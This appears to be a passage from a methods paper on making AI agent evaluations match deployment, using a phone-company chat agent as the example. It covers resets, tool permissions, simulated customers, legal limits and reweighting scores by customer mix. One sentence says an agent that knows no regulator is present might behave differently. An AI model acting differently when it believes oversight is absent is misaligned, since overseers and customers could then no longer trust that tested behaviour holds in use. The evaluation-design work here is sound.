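An evaluator can state these decisions in a short declaration published with the score. Suppose a phone company wants an agent for its online chat, and the claim is that the agent will correctly resolve a certain share of requests without human help. The agent will be able to change plans, sell extra data and refund up to $50. The evaluator starts with a typical simulation and lists how it differs from the company's chat.

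| Feature | Evaluation condition | Deployment condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | The agent gets five tries at each request and the best one counts. The database is restored after every try. | The agent gets one try, and it can't take back a refund or a message. | **Remove** the extra tries. **Disclose** that the database is still restored between customers. |
| Tool permissions | The agent can sell data to suspended lines and refund any amount. | The billing software rejects both suspended lines and refunds above $50. | **Remove** the extra permissions, and add the real option of passing a case to a supervisor. |
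| Response time | The simulated customer waits indefinitely. | Many customers leave after about a minute, and the company pays for every model call. | **Charge for** delay by having the customer leave, and report the cost per resolved request. |
| User cooperation | The customer is polite and gives every detail at once. | Customers forget account numbers, answer half a question, write in other languages or get angry. | **Randomise** these traits at the rates found in past chats. **Disclose** that the customers are simulated. |
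| Legal limits | A sale counts as a success even if the agent misstated the price. | Consumer law and company policy forbid this. | **Remove** the credit by failing the conversation, and report violations separately. **Disclose** that the simulation has no regulator. |

The right treatment depends on how the evaluation differs from deployment. It makes sense to remove an action if the deployed agent won't have it or mustn't use it, and to charge the agent for an action if it is available at a price the evaluator can estimate. If a condition varies from one customer to the next, it makes sense to randomise it. Liu and colleagues also recommend randomising typing errors, timeouts and partial failures.

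Disclosing the difference is enough only when it can't plausibly change the claim, or when the evaluator can't remove it and readers can tell whether it raises or lowers the score. For example, restoring the database between customers is probably harmless if customers have separate accounts, but it would matter if one customer's request could use up stock that the next customer wanted.

These disclosures are for people who read the score. The agent should get the instructions it will have in deployment, because an agent that knows there is no regulator might behave differently. This is compatible with Bellibatlu and colleagues' rule as long as the tools work as described.

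Randomising requires the right proportions. Suppose the agent resolves 80% of requests from cooperative customers and 50% from difficult ones. If the test uses equal numbers of each, the agent scores 65%. If only 20% of the company's customers are difficult, the forecast should be

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%.

The evaluator should publish each group's results as well as the average. If the company later moves its simple requests to an automatic form and the share of difficult customers in the chat rises to 40%, it can calculate a new forecast of 68% without rerunning the test, provided the agent still does as well within each group.
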